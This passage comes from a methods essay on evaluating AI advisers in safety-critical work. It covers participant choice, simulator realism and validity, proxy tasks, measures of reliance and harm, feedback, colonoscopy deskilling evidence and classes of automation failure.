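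The students improved over the four trials, so part of their initial disadvantage was evidently unfamiliarity with the task, which a little practice can remove. A researcher who tested them once, or averaged all four trials, would mistake some of that unfamiliarity for a lack of expertise. Researchers should therefore let students practise until their scores level off before comparing them with operators or measuring the effect of an AI.

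The result supports only a narrow conclusion, though. Rancor's simplicity narrows the gap between the groups by helping students and by keeping operators from using much of what they know about their own plant. The early trials also contained no component faults, so participants had nothing to diagnose. Sixteen students are too few to show that two groups are equally accurate, and similar averages can hide different mistakes. For example, students might lose points by choosing the wrong control, and operators by doing what would have been right at their own plant.

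Researchers have also tried to estimate how often operators would make errors in a full-scope simulator, where data are scarce, from what students do in a simple one. A framework called the Simplified Human Error Experimental Program takes this approach with Rancor and another reduced simulator. The approach is attractive because students can supply hundreds of trials in the time it takes to arrange one session with a crew.

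A simple version of the inference uses two ratios:

**operators' error rate in the full-scope simulator = students' error rate in the microworld × (operators' rate ÷ students' rate, both in the microworld) × (full-scope rate ÷ microworld rate, both for operators)**

Suppose that students make errors in 12 of 100 microworld trials and operators in 4 of 100, so the operators' error rate is one-third of the students'. Suppose also that operators make errors 1.5 times as often in the full-scope simulator as in the microworld. If students then make errors in 15% of trials on a new task, the predicted rate for operators in the full-scope simulator is 15% × 1/3 × 1.5, or 7.5%.

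The prediction is very uncertain because the first ratio is based on only 4 and 12 errors. Even if every trial is independent, the ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from about one-ninth to one. The predicted error rate could then be anywhere from about 2.5% to 22%, before allowing for uncertainty in the other two numbers. Testing more students would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the operators' four errors.

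The calculation also assumes that both ratios stay the same from one task to the next. This is plausible if both tasks consist of finding a control and moving it, but it may be badly wrong for diagnosis. If a fault closely resembles a more common one, operators might recognise the familiar pattern and misdiagnose 20% of cases, while students following the written procedure misdiagnose 15%. The first ratio would then be four-thirds instead of one-third, and the prediction would be four times too low.

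Researchers can test the method by setting aside some tasks that operators have already performed in the full-scope simulator, predicting operators' error rates on them from student data, and comparing the predictions with the results. These tasks should include diagnosis, because accurate predictions on procedural tasks do not show that the method works for tasks that require an understanding of the plant.

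### Choosing participants

As a practical rule, students can stand in for operators if a careful newcomer could do the task correctly using only the display, the written instructions and the study's training, and if operators would do it in much the same way. If doing the task well depends on knowing how the plant behaves, on habits formed with existing equipment or on experience of failures, the study needs participants with that background.

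| Question about the AI or display | Suitable participants |
|---|---|
| Can people find the right control and read its label? | Students, if the labels mean as much to them as to operators |
| Which of two displays makes a gauge change easier to notice? | Students |
| Do people carry out a written step correctly when the AI presents it? | Students, with a check on operators for shortcuts |
| How often will crews miss a change or skip a step? | Working operators, because the answer is a rate for them |
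| Does a new interface disrupt existing habits? | People experienced with the old one |
| Will a crew notice that the AI's diagnosis is wrong? | Working operators |
| Will a crew abandon a procedure that doesn't fit the fault? | Working operators, with freedom to choose |

The last row depends on the study's design as much as on its participants. Recruiting licensed crews achieves little if a researcher tells them every step to take. Simplifying a fault until students can diagnose it doesn't make them suitable for a diagnosis study either, because the study then measures performance on a different problem. Reweighting the results cannot supply the missing effect on experts.

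Former operators and instructors are a sensible compromise when working crews are unavailable. They understand the process and can spot advice that makes no physical sense. But they may be out of practice or know a different plant, and they no longer share a shift with colleagues who would question their decisions. Instructors also practise simulated accidents unusually often, so they may recognise a planted failure sooner than a crew that has seen few recent failures.

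Researchers who use students should also have a small group of operators perform the same task, and should compare the AI's effect on each group rather than the groups' average scores. If the AI adviser cuts students' misses from 30% to 20% and operators' from 6% to 4%, the groups differ greatly in skill but the adviser helps both. If it cuts students' misses to 20% but raises operators' from 6% to 8%, the student result would wrongly suggest that the adviser helps operators. A study with only a few crews could fail to detect an increase that small, so a study used for a safety decision needs enough operators to detect a harm that would be unacceptable at the plant.

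## Making the task, the AI system and the measures resemble the work

Even a study of licensed crews can mislead if the task, the AI or the scoring differs from the job in a way that changes the result. No study can copy everything about a workplace, so researchers have to decide which features matter for their claim.

### Physical, functional and psychological realism

Simulation researchers call realism "fidelity". ShadowBox Training's *Thoughts on Training Fidelity* describes physical fidelity as whether the environment looks real and functional fidelity as whether it acts real. Psychological fidelity is whether the task requires the same thinking as the job.

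A study can have one kind of realism without the others. The students in the NRC's experiments worked at panels resembling a reactor's, but the gauges followed a script regardless of what the students did. The Rancor microworld looks little like a control room, but its simulated plant responds to the person running it. In a study of an AI that diagnoses faults, a plain list of readings could be more psychologically realistic than either, provided participants have to work out which reading to check next. An exact replica of a control room loses much of its psychological realism if a researcher tells the crew what to do at each step.

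*Guiding Framework for Driver Assessment Using Driving Simulators* adds emotional fidelity, which means evoking feelings such as fear of an accident. This is probably the hardest kind to achieve, because participants know that nobody will get hurt.

Physical realism is the easiest kind of realism to see, and reviewers may give it too much credit. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon examined 44 comparisons of simulated and real driving in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*. The simulators reproduced real driving, at least in relative terms, in about half of the studies and failed in a third. They found no straightforward relationship between how realistic a simulator was and how well its results matched real driving.

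### Relative and absolute validity

Driving is useful for testing simulators because researchers can repeat a simulated task on a real road, whereas they can't cause a reactor accident to compare with a simulated one. A simulator has absolute validity if it reproduces the size of an effect, and relative validity if it reproduces the effect's direction or relative size. Suppose an alarm adviser saves crews 20 seconds in the simulator. For that effect, the simulator has absolute validity if the adviser also saves 20 seconds in the control room, and relative validity if the adviser saves only 8 seconds there.

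Some researchers instead use "absolute validity" to mean that raw scores in the simulator match those in real work. Such a match is neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting an effect. Crews could be ten seconds slower in the simulator both with and without the adviser, and the simulator would still measure the 20-second saving correctly.

Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, gave 24 drivers a placebo and two different doses of THC, the main active compound in cannabis, each on a separate day. On each day, the drivers drove on a motorway and then in a simulator. The main measure was weaving, calculated as the standard deviation of the car's position in its lane.

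| Weaving, in centimetres | Placebo | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the road | 19.58 | 20.99 (+1.41) | 22.05 (+2.47) |
| In the simulator | 20.27 | 21.13 (+0.86) | 23.27 (+3.00) |

The effects went in the same direction in the simulator and on the road, and their sizes were roughly similar. However, the low dose had a statistically significant effect only on the road. This doesn't prove that the simulator was less sensitive, because the increases of 1.41 and 0.86 did not differ significantly. Drivers did seem to vary more in the simulator, which makes a small effect harder to detect. A simulator study that finds no harm from an AI may have missed a small effect for the same reason.

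Validity also depends on the measure. In the same study, the low dose delayed drivers' reactions to a lead car's speed changes by 0.95 seconds on the road but only 0.12 seconds in the simulator. Veldstra and colleagues concluded that car-following was not comparable between the two, although, judging by the degrees of freedom, only about 11 drivers had complete data.

In *Evaluation of measures of impairment in real and simulated driving* (2016), 20 men drove after drinking alcohol, and the simulator again matched the test track on some measures but not others. Alcohol affected weaving about as much on the track as in the simulator. In the simulator, it also worsened reactions to unexpected incidents and observance of red lights, but the researchers did not detect these effects on the track. Validating the simulator on weaving alone would therefore have given no good reason to trust its results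 on red lights.

The best-known comparison of simulator and road driving with automation is less convincing than it looks. In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator and 12 others in a Tesla on public motorways. A voice asked drivers to take back control when nothing was wrong. The median time was 4.56 seconds in the simulator and 3.08 seconds on the road. The researchers concluded that the simulator lacked absolute validity but had strong relative validity, because the times in the two settings correlated at 0.97.

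But they had sorted both lists from fastest to slowest before correlating them, and almost any two sets of response times correlate strongly after sorting. The correlation shows that both settings had many quick responses and a few very slow ones, not that the simulator predicts an effect. The medians allow a more direct check. In the simulator, taking control back took longer than handing it over (4.56 against 4.20 seconds), while on the road it took slightly less time (3.08 against 3.18). These differences are small, so the reversal may not be meaningful, but the medians don't support the idea that the direction of an effect carries over from the simulator to the road.

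The vehicles and drivers also differed. Simulator drivers had to press a button on a touchscreen, while Tesla drivers could use a pedal, a stalk or the steering wheel. The Tesla drivers had extra training and had used driver-assistance systems before. Any of these differences could have made the Tesla drivers faster.

Two simulators can give similar results and still predict real driving poorly. Groeger and Murphy, in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, tested 30 drivers in a desktop simulator, a simulator built around a full-sized car, and a real car with a professional assessor. Results from the two simulators were largely the same, but they had little relation to the faults the assessor recorded. The weak relation may be partly due to comparing speeds and reaction times with an expert's judgement of faults.

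Groeger and Murphy also cite an earlier review of 33 validation studies, only six of which demonstrated absolute validity. The review concluded that relative validity was sufficient for most purposes. That is reasonable for choosing the better of two displays, but relative validity is not enough for deciding how many seconds of warning a driver needs or whether a plant can remove an operator from each shift.

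### Predicting the AI's answer or making the decision

Many experiments on explainable AI have asked participants to predict what the AI will decide. This is a proxy task, a convenient substitute for making the decision the AI is meant to support. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether the two tasks give the same results.

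The two online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals. The question was always whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time and explained its answers either by showing four meals it considered similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Participants saw one style of explanation for twelve questions and the other for the remaining twelve.

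In the proxy experiment, participants learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision experiment, they saw the AI's recommendation and judged the fat content themselves. The decision experiment also had 18 people who received no AI help and 19 who received recommendations without explanations.

| | Predicting the AI | Deciding with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who saw explanations | 183 | 65 |
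| Style more participants trusted | Similar meals (58%) | Ingredients (65%) |
| Style more participants preferred | Similar meals (62%) | Ingredients (63%) |
| Correct answers overall | 64% with either style | 74%, with no significant difference between styles |
| Correct answers when the AI erred | Meals 40%, ingredients 41% | Meals 63%, ingredients 48% |

People who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors with them. Participants in the proxy experiment happened to prefer the other style, which later helped people catch more errors, but their own accuracy did not show this advantage.

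Overall accuracy nearly hid the difference in the decision experiment too. When the AI was right, participants were correct 78% of the time with similar meals and 81% with ingredients. Weighting by the AI's 75% accuracy gives:

- Similar meals: (0.75 × 78) + (0.25 × 63) = 74.25%.
- Ingredients: (0.75 × 81) + (0.25 × 48) = 72.75%.

A 15-point difference in catching errors shrank to 1.5 points in overall accuracy. If the AI were almost never wrong, the same figures would make people using ingredients more accurate on average, even though they would still miss more of its errors.

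Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people avoid mental effort when they can. People predicting the AI's answer have to study its explanation, whereas people making a decision can just accept its recommendation. They also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the explanations that showed similar meals, as participants in the proxy experiment had. Talking through each decision may have made them examine the explanations more closely, although they were also a different kind of participant. Asking operators to think aloud in a study could also change how they reason.

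The researchers repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results. But they did not randomly assign people to the two tasks, which also differed in pay ($2 and $5) and slightly in the wording of the explanations. The "actual" decision was also a judgement about a photograph, made by online workers with nothing at stake. Without AI help, participants got 46% of these yes-or-no questions right, slightly worse than guessing, so they had little knowledge to check the AI against. The experiments are good evidence that a proxy task can mislead, but they don't show how often it does.

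Later work supports the warning about ratings better than the finding about explanations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* stresses that trust ratings do not show whether people accept the right advice. It lists example-based explanations among the methods that do not affect this, and explanations that invite deductive reasoning among those that improve it. That is roughly the reverse of the 2020 result on catching errors. The review also reports benefits from cognitive forcing, such as making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Some newer experiments separate errors in the advice from errors in the explanation, because an AI can give a correct recommendation for a wrong reason.

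### Treating the AI as part of the design

An unrealistic AI can undermine a study even when the rest of the study is realistic. De Winter, Stanton and Eisma (2021), in *Is the take-over paradigm a mere convenience?*, criticise research, including their own, on how quickly drivers take over from automation. They cite a review of 129 studies, 96% of them in simulators. For 93% of the reported takeover times, the car had warned the driver. In real self-driving test cars, by contrast, human safety drivers initiated about three-quarters of nearly 160,000 disengagements, usually before the automation had recognised a problem.

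The usual warning time was seven seconds, which at 120 km/h means detecting an obstacle 233 metres ahead. De Winter and colleagues argue that a car able to do this reliably should also be able to brake or steer around the obstacle. If a study's automation warns of every hazard but the real system fails without warning, a better steering wheel or a wider screen would not correct the mismatch.

Researchers who script an AI's advice also have to invent its errors. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiments, the simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who looked could see the mistake from the explanation. A real model might give a wrong diagnosis and explain it convincingly by citing gauge readings that fit it. Operators who catch scripted errors could miss errors of this kind.

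Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023) used the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden human plays the AI, in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*. Twenty drivers used what appeared to be an automated driving system in real rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area, and could do other things while it was active. But a human stand-in probably won't make a machine's characteristic mistakes, so the method suits questions about handing over control better than questions about catching errors.

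Real generative AI creates the opposite problem, because it can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the alarm adviser gives the right cause in 80% of runs for each of five dangerous faults, and researchers record one answer per fault to show to every participant. In about a third of such studies (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%), all five recorded answers would be right, so the adviser would appear flawless on dangerous faults.

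Letting each crew use the live model avoids this, but crews then get different advice. A sensible compromise is to record perhaps twenty of the real model's answers for each fault and give each crew one at random. Any errors are then ones the model actually made, and researchers know what each crew saw. This works for a single piece of advice but not for a conversation, where each answer depends on what the operator typed before.

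Park, Dillmann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab*, offer guidelines based on their reflections on what went wrong in four of their own studies, two of in-car assistants and two of image-generation tools for designers. They recommend choosing the prototype to fit the question, preparing a fallback for when the model fails, and logging prompts, outputs and delays. The log should mark events such as a response that took more than three seconds or contained an invented fact. No trial has shown that following the guidelines improves results, but keeping a detailed log takes little effort and is obviously useful.

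Some of the advice needs to be applied with care in a safety study. In one of the four studies, the team reduced the assistant's false statements by adding examples to its instructions. This is sensible when testing a voice interface, but it changes the error rate that a safety study needs to measure. Another team alternated between two image models to keep response times acceptable. In a trial of an AI's effect, the two models would be separate treatments, which researchers would need to assign at random or at least report separately.

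Park and colleagues also found that separating sessions with and without false statements made usability ratings easier to interpret. But the two sets of sessions may not be comparable, because people who ask harder questions probably receive more false statements. Discarding their sessions would then make the assistant look better than it is.

Models also change faster than research is published. Park and colleagues ran their studies between January 2024 and September 2025 with models including GPT-4o and DALL·E 2, which newer models had surpassed by the time the paper came out in 2026. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the whole study. This keeps the study interpretable but does not ensure that the tested version will be available later.

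To find out whether a result still applies after the AI system is updated, researchers can keep their test cases and run the new version on them. If it makes the same kinds of errors at a similar rate, the old result is still reasonable evidence. If it makes half as many errors but explains them more persuasively, researchers need to test people again. Using two or three different models from the start also helps, because a benefit that appears with only one of them is unlikely to be a general effect of AI advice.

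### Choosing what to measure

Trust and preference ratings are easy to collect and can predict whether people will want to use a system, but the meal experiments show that they cannot establish that the system is safe. Usability scores for generative AI can also be misread. In Park and colleagues' studies, interviews suggested that low scores often reflected delays and false statements rather than the interface.

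Thirteen of the reliance experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. Researchers need to measure both, because a warning that makes operators suspicious of all the AI's advice will reduce over-reliance but also cause them to reject good advice. Counting how often people agree with the AI is not enough, since agreement is good only when the AI is right.

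Two newer measures look only at cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ in correctness:

- **relative AI reliance = share of initially wrong answers that the person corrects after right advice**
- **relative self-reliance = share of initially right answers that the person keeps despite wrong advice**

These measures separate good judgement from lucky agreement, but they can rest on very few cases. If the AI is wrong on 10 of 40 alarms and an operator's first answer is right on 6 of those 10, relative self-reliance is calculated from only those six decisions. Both measures also ignore cases where the operator's first answer and the AI's advice are both wrong. In a control room these may be the most dangerous cases, because neither is likely to correct the other.

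Accuracy may cover only the part of the job that the AI makes easier, although it seems a safer measure because it captures the result. Of the 22 studies in the review, 16 used it. The 2026 trial guidelines also warn that fluent AI-written text can raise scores without any improvement in skill, so an expert grading operators' written diagnoses might be grading the AI's writing.

Studies that measure response time should report its spread as well as its average. In the Tesla study, the median driver took back control in about 3 seconds, but the slowest response took more than 15. Eriksson and colleagues therefore advise designing for the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile instead of the average. Speed is also an ambiguous measure of diagnosis, since an operator who immediately accepts a wrong suggestion will look efficient. Testing situation awareness might reveal such a problem earlier,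 although researchers disagree about how to measure it.

None of these measures accounts for how much damage an error does. Suppose crews face 950 minor faults and 50 dangerous ones. The adviser has learned mainly from minor faults and sometimes mistakes a dangerous fault for a common minor one.

| | Without adviser | With adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Minor faults missed, of 950 | 95 | 38 |
| Dangerous faults missed, of 50 | 2 | 7 |
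| All faults missed, of 1,000 | 97 | 45 |
| Accuracy | 90.3% | 95.5% |

Accuracy rises by more than 5 points and total misses fall from 97 to 45, but crews miss 7 dangerous faults instead of 2. If a dangerous miss does 100 times as much harm as a minor one, total harm rises from 95 + (2 × 100) = 295 to 38 + (7 × 100) = 738.

Readers who disagree with the figure of 100 can still work out whether they would install the adviser. It prevents 57 minor misses and causes 5 dangerous ones, so it does net harm if a dangerous miss is more than 11.4 (57 ÷ 5) times as bad as a minor one. Researchers should choose the weights before seeing the results and report minor and dangerous misses separately, so that readers can apply their own weights.

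Irish driving examiners use a different rule. In the test that Groeger and Murphy used, one dangerous fault fails a candidate, however well they drive otherwise. Nine less serious faults in total also fail a candidate, or fewer if they are of the same type. A plant could likewise reject any adviser that increases dangerous misses beyond a set limit, however much it reduces minor ones. Either approach needs enough dangerous faults to measure, so researchers will usually have to oversample them.

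### The case against maximum realism

Realistic studies are expensive, and Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that requiring them for every new idea could slow research. They are also harder to control, since crews can reach a good outcome in different ways. If this variation doubles the standard deviation of scores from 12 points to 24, detecting a 6-point benefit will require 256 people per group instead of 64.

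A realistic task also produces more things to measure, so it is more important to choose the main outcome in advance. Groeger and Murphy's simulators recorded more than 40 variables, and the researchers used data from earlier participants to decide which ones mattered.

A simpler study can sometimes answer the question better. Park and colleagues used a paper prototype to learn whether designers preferred typing, sketching or writing notes on an image. A working system would have added delays and strange pictures unrelated to that choice. De Winter and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to know how warning sounds affect reaction time should run a basic perception experiment instead of using a driving simulator. Some realistic tests are also too dangerous. De Winter and colleagues doubt that an ethics board would let researchers surprise distracted drivers with a real obstacle without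 extreme precautions, such as using a balloon.

These arguments justify leaving out features that don't affect the result, but they don't justify leaving out the difficult part of the job for convenience. De Winter and colleagues suspect that warning times of five to seven seconds became popular partly because they produce tidy data. Shorter warning times make some participants crash, and longer ones make response times vary widely.

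### Deciding which features to copy

Researchers can start from the claim and list the steps by which the AI is supposed to change the outcome. With the alarm adviser, the operator notices an alarm, reads the suggestion, decides whether to check it, looks at other gauges and then acts. For each step, researchers should ask what in the workplace could make the operator behave differently. Features that could change the effect need to be realistic, and the others can be simple.

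| Claim | What must be realistic | What can be simple |
|---|---|---|
| One display makes a changing gauge easier to notice than another | Size and speed of the change, other gauges competing for attention | Plant physics, the rest of the room |
| Explanations help operators reject wrong advice | The AI's own errors, the readings needed to check them, freedom to ignore the explanation | Appearance of the panels |
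| The adviser saves 20 seconds per fault | Controls, AI response time, other duties, crew communication | Details that crews neither use nor notice |
| The adviser does not increase dangerous misses | Dangerous faults, the AI's errors on them, crew procedures, freedom to choose a response | Decoration, equipment unrelated to the faults |

When researchers are unsure whether a feature of the real work affects the results, they can run sessions with and without it. For example, operators could run the plant while diagnosing a fault in half of the sessions and only diagnose the fault in the other half. If the AI adviser raises correct diagnoses by 8 percentage points when operators only diagnose but by just 1 point when they also run the plant, later studies need to include the plant duties. If the benefit is 8 points in both conditions, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out an important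 difference, later studies of the same claim can omit those duties and spend the money on more crews or faults.

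## How long participants use the system and which failures they meet

In a typical human–AI experiment, participants use an unfamiliar system once, for an hour. A crew might use the same alarm adviser for years, and the way they work with it will change.

### What changes with use

Users learn where an AI adviser makes mistakes. An operator who has seen it report a pump fault three times when a valve was leaking will check the valve next time. But if the adviser is wrong once in a thousand cases and a crew handles ten alarms a shift, the crew sees an error about once in a hundred shifts, and it could be years before anyone sees the same mistake three times. Students in a study who get ten wrong suggestions in forty alarms see more errors in an hour than the crew sees in several years.

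Trust also changes with use. At first it depends largely on what people have been told about the system, and later it depends more on whether the system has done better or worse than they expected.

Operators learn as they use a system, but they also form habits that work against that learning. After several hundred correct suggestions, an operator may still glance at the gauges but no longer expect a reading that conflicts with the adviser's suggestion. An operator who seldom diagnoses faults unaided may also get worse at it, which matters when the adviser fails or is switched off.

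Short studies capture some of what participants learn while using a system, but little of the habits they form or the skills they lose, so they could make some AI systems look worse than they are and others look better.

### Does missing feedback make human–AI teams look worse?

The best-known pessimistic result comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who pooled 106 experiments from 74 papers. They compared people working with an AI against the better of the two working alone. For example, if operators diagnose 80% of faults alone, the AI diagnoses 90% and the two together diagnose 87%, the combination does better than the operators but 3 points worse than the AI. Researchers call a gain over the better of the two "synergy". On average, the combinations showed no synergy and did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95% confidence interval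 0.07 to 0.39 worse).

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) suspected that the experiments had given people too little chance to learn, and recoded all 370 results in the meta-analysis for *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*. The typical participant did 30 trials in one session, with no practice, and never found out which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer, usually after every case. All 370 results came from artificial settings in which people had a single task, and 332 came from single sessions.

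| Conditions | Synergy without feedback | Synergy with feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
| With AI explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

The figures are in standard deviations, with 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals. The differences don't match the gaps between the columns because the model estimates them separately. When participants saw explanations but got no feedback, the human–AI combination clearly did worse than the better of the two alone. When they had both, the combination tended to do better, though the interval includes zero. Berger and colleagues infer that explanations help only if people can find out when to believe the AI. Without explanations, there was no good evidence that feedback made a difference.

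This evidence is suggestive but limited. No experiment in the set randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so the experiments with feedback may have differed in other ways. The pattern did hold when the researchers adjusted for the factors in the original meta-analysis one at a time. Only 24 results combined feedback with explanations. Only three of the papers with feedback tracked how people's use of the AI changed from trial to trial, which would show any learning. The others averaged early and late trials together, which could hide improvement.

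Researchers should find out what feedback the workplace gives and reproduce it in the study, even if that means giving participants none. In some workplaces, operators see the result at once, as when they close a valve and the level stops falling. In others, a maintenance team opens the pump a week later and nobody tells the shift that made the diagnosis what was found. Berger and colleagues point out that delayed or noisy feedback obstructs learning, so a study that reveals the answer after every alarm would overstate what that shift can learn.

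### Endoscopists without their AI

The strongest evidence that routine use of an AI could erode professional performance comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI which marks possible polyps on the screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers could therefore compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, while staff got used to the system.

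The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancer).

| | Before AI arrived | After, on days without AI | After, on days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
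| With at least one adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times their earlier level. The average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The number of advanced adenomas did not change.

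The last column of the table shows that, even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided a few months earlier. This complicates a simple explanation based on lost skill. Their skill may have declined so far that the AI could not make up for it, or something else may have changed that lowered detection both with and without the AI.

Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. The later patients had a median age of 59 instead of 62, and the reasons for their examinations differed. Age alone can't explain much of the drop in detection. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or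 over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to fall by 29 percentage points to lower detection by 6 points. A three-year shift in the median age is far too small for that. The reason for the examination is harder to rule out, because it wasn't recorded for 37% of patients.

Busier doctors may also have hurried, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, suggests seasonal variation and general trends over time as other possible explanations. It found no other study with direct evidence that clinicians lose skill after using AI.

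The interval around the 6-point fall may be too narrow as well. The statistical model allowed for differences in how many adenomas endoscopists usually found, but used the same AI effect for all of them. Results differed a good deal between centres, and detection rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had started highest. Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be lower next time, could explain the larger falls at those two centres but not the fall in the average.

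Budzyń and colleagues argue that doctors with so much experience were unlikely to change over a few months for reasons unrelated to the AI. That experience also makes it unlikely that they forgot how to recognise an adenoma. A drop in vigilance seems more plausible than a loss of skill, and the researchers suggest that people used to decision support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes moved less while they used an AI polyp detector.

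In a letter with the same title as the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". Doctors who can rely on the AI to spot polyps may focus instead on exposing more of the bowel lining or judging which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The audits would be useful under any interpretation, because an adenoma missed on a day without AI poses the same risk to the patient whatever the reason.

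In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described the study as hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. A comparison group would help most. Suppose unaided detection falls from 28% to 22% at centres that adopt an AI, and from 28% to 25% over the same months at centres that do not. The AI would account for 3 of the 6 points if detection would otherwise have changed equally at both sets of centres. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a prospective trial that came after the Polish study, reports that evidence is still scarce on whether these tools improve or erode doctors' skills.

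The finding also suggests that when doctors in an ordinary AI trial alternate between days with and without the AI, the days without it may no longer represent normal practice. Here the AI appeared to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3% within the same period, but detection with the AI was no higher than in the months before it arrived. A trial in which each crew works both with and without the alarm adviser could have the same problem, so researchers should measure unaided performance before anyone has used the adviser.

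### Three months with a robot adviser

A long study does not necessarily measure the effects of long use. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 U.S. military cadets worked with an adviser for three months in a command-and-control simulation that was part of a course. The researchers randomly assigned 41 cadets to a humanoid robot and 21 to a human. Both advisers gave the same kinds of help with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

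At the end, the cadets faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians (about 6 million deaths) to the reverse (about 4 million). They chose first without advice, again after the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, and a third time after the adviser recommended minimising civilian deaths.

After the first recommendation, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their answer, at nearly the same rate with a robot (20 of 41, 49%) as with a human (10 of 21, 48%). Twenty-eight of those 30 changed it again after the opposite recommendation. About two-thirds of the cadets ended with their original answer, and most of the others ended with one that was more protective of civilians.

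The experiment shows that cadets who have known a robot adviser for three months will often revise a hypothetical moral judgement when it makes a recommendation. It can't show how much the three months contributed, because the "baseline" choice came after them and no group met the robot for the first time on the day of the test. Cadets who had known the robot for ten minutes might have changed their answers just as often. Some of the changes may also come from being asked to reconsider, since no one answered the question again without receiving advice.

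The near-identical figures for robot and human are also imprecise. They differ by 1 percentage point, but with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 25 points in one direction to 27 in the other.

Calendar time is a poor measure of exposure. When asked to explain a choice, one cadet with a human adviser wrote, "I do not remember who the SIEMA was" (SIEMA was the study's name for the adviser). A paper that reports three months of use should also report how many hours people spent with the system, how many pieces of advice they received and how many of those were wrong. To show the effects of use, it also needs a measurement at the start and a comparison group that did not use the system.

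### Three classes of automation failure

What people learn from a system depends on how it fails, however long they use it. A dispute over their control room experiments prompted Skraaning and Jamieson to sort automation failures into three classes. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) summarise these classes in *Framing Automation and Human Error*.

| Class | What goes wrong | Example | Equivalent for the alarm adviser |
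|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary failure | One part or function of the automation fails by itself | A warning tool in simulated air traffic control misses two aircraft on a collision course, for no visible reason | It names the wrong cause although its data are correct |
| Systemic failure | The automation, the equipment that feeds it and other systems interact badly | A faulty sensor makes an airliner's software push the nose down | A stuck sensor leads it to a wrong diagnosis |
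| Human–automation interaction breakdown | The design doesn't fit what people can see or understand | An autopilot changes mode by itself and surprises the pilots | It stops using some of its sensors without telling anyone |

The Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, is the example of a systemic failure. Its MCAS software was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. According to Van Paassen and colleagues, the software trimmed the nose down for 8.5 seconds if the autopilot was off, the flaps were in and a sensor reported that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It repeated this for as long as those conditions held. A failed sensor gave that reading when the aircraft was flying normally, and the software responded as designed. The designers had expected pilots to treat any malfunction as a runaway trim, for which they had a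 checklist. But the same sensor failure set off several other alarms, and the pilots were busy with those when the nose began to drop.

The type of failure affects whether an operator can catch it. Students given a scripted wrong diagnosis can check it against correct gauges. But if one stuck sensor feeds both the gauge and the adviser, an operator who checks the adviser's suggestion will find that the gauge appears to confirm it. The operator then needs knowledge of the plant to catch the error. Van Paassen and colleagues make a similar point about the 737 MAX. Someone watching the sensor signal would have seen it indicate a stall throughout a normal take-off and climb and concluded that the sensor was broken, but the pilots' instruments did not show that signal.

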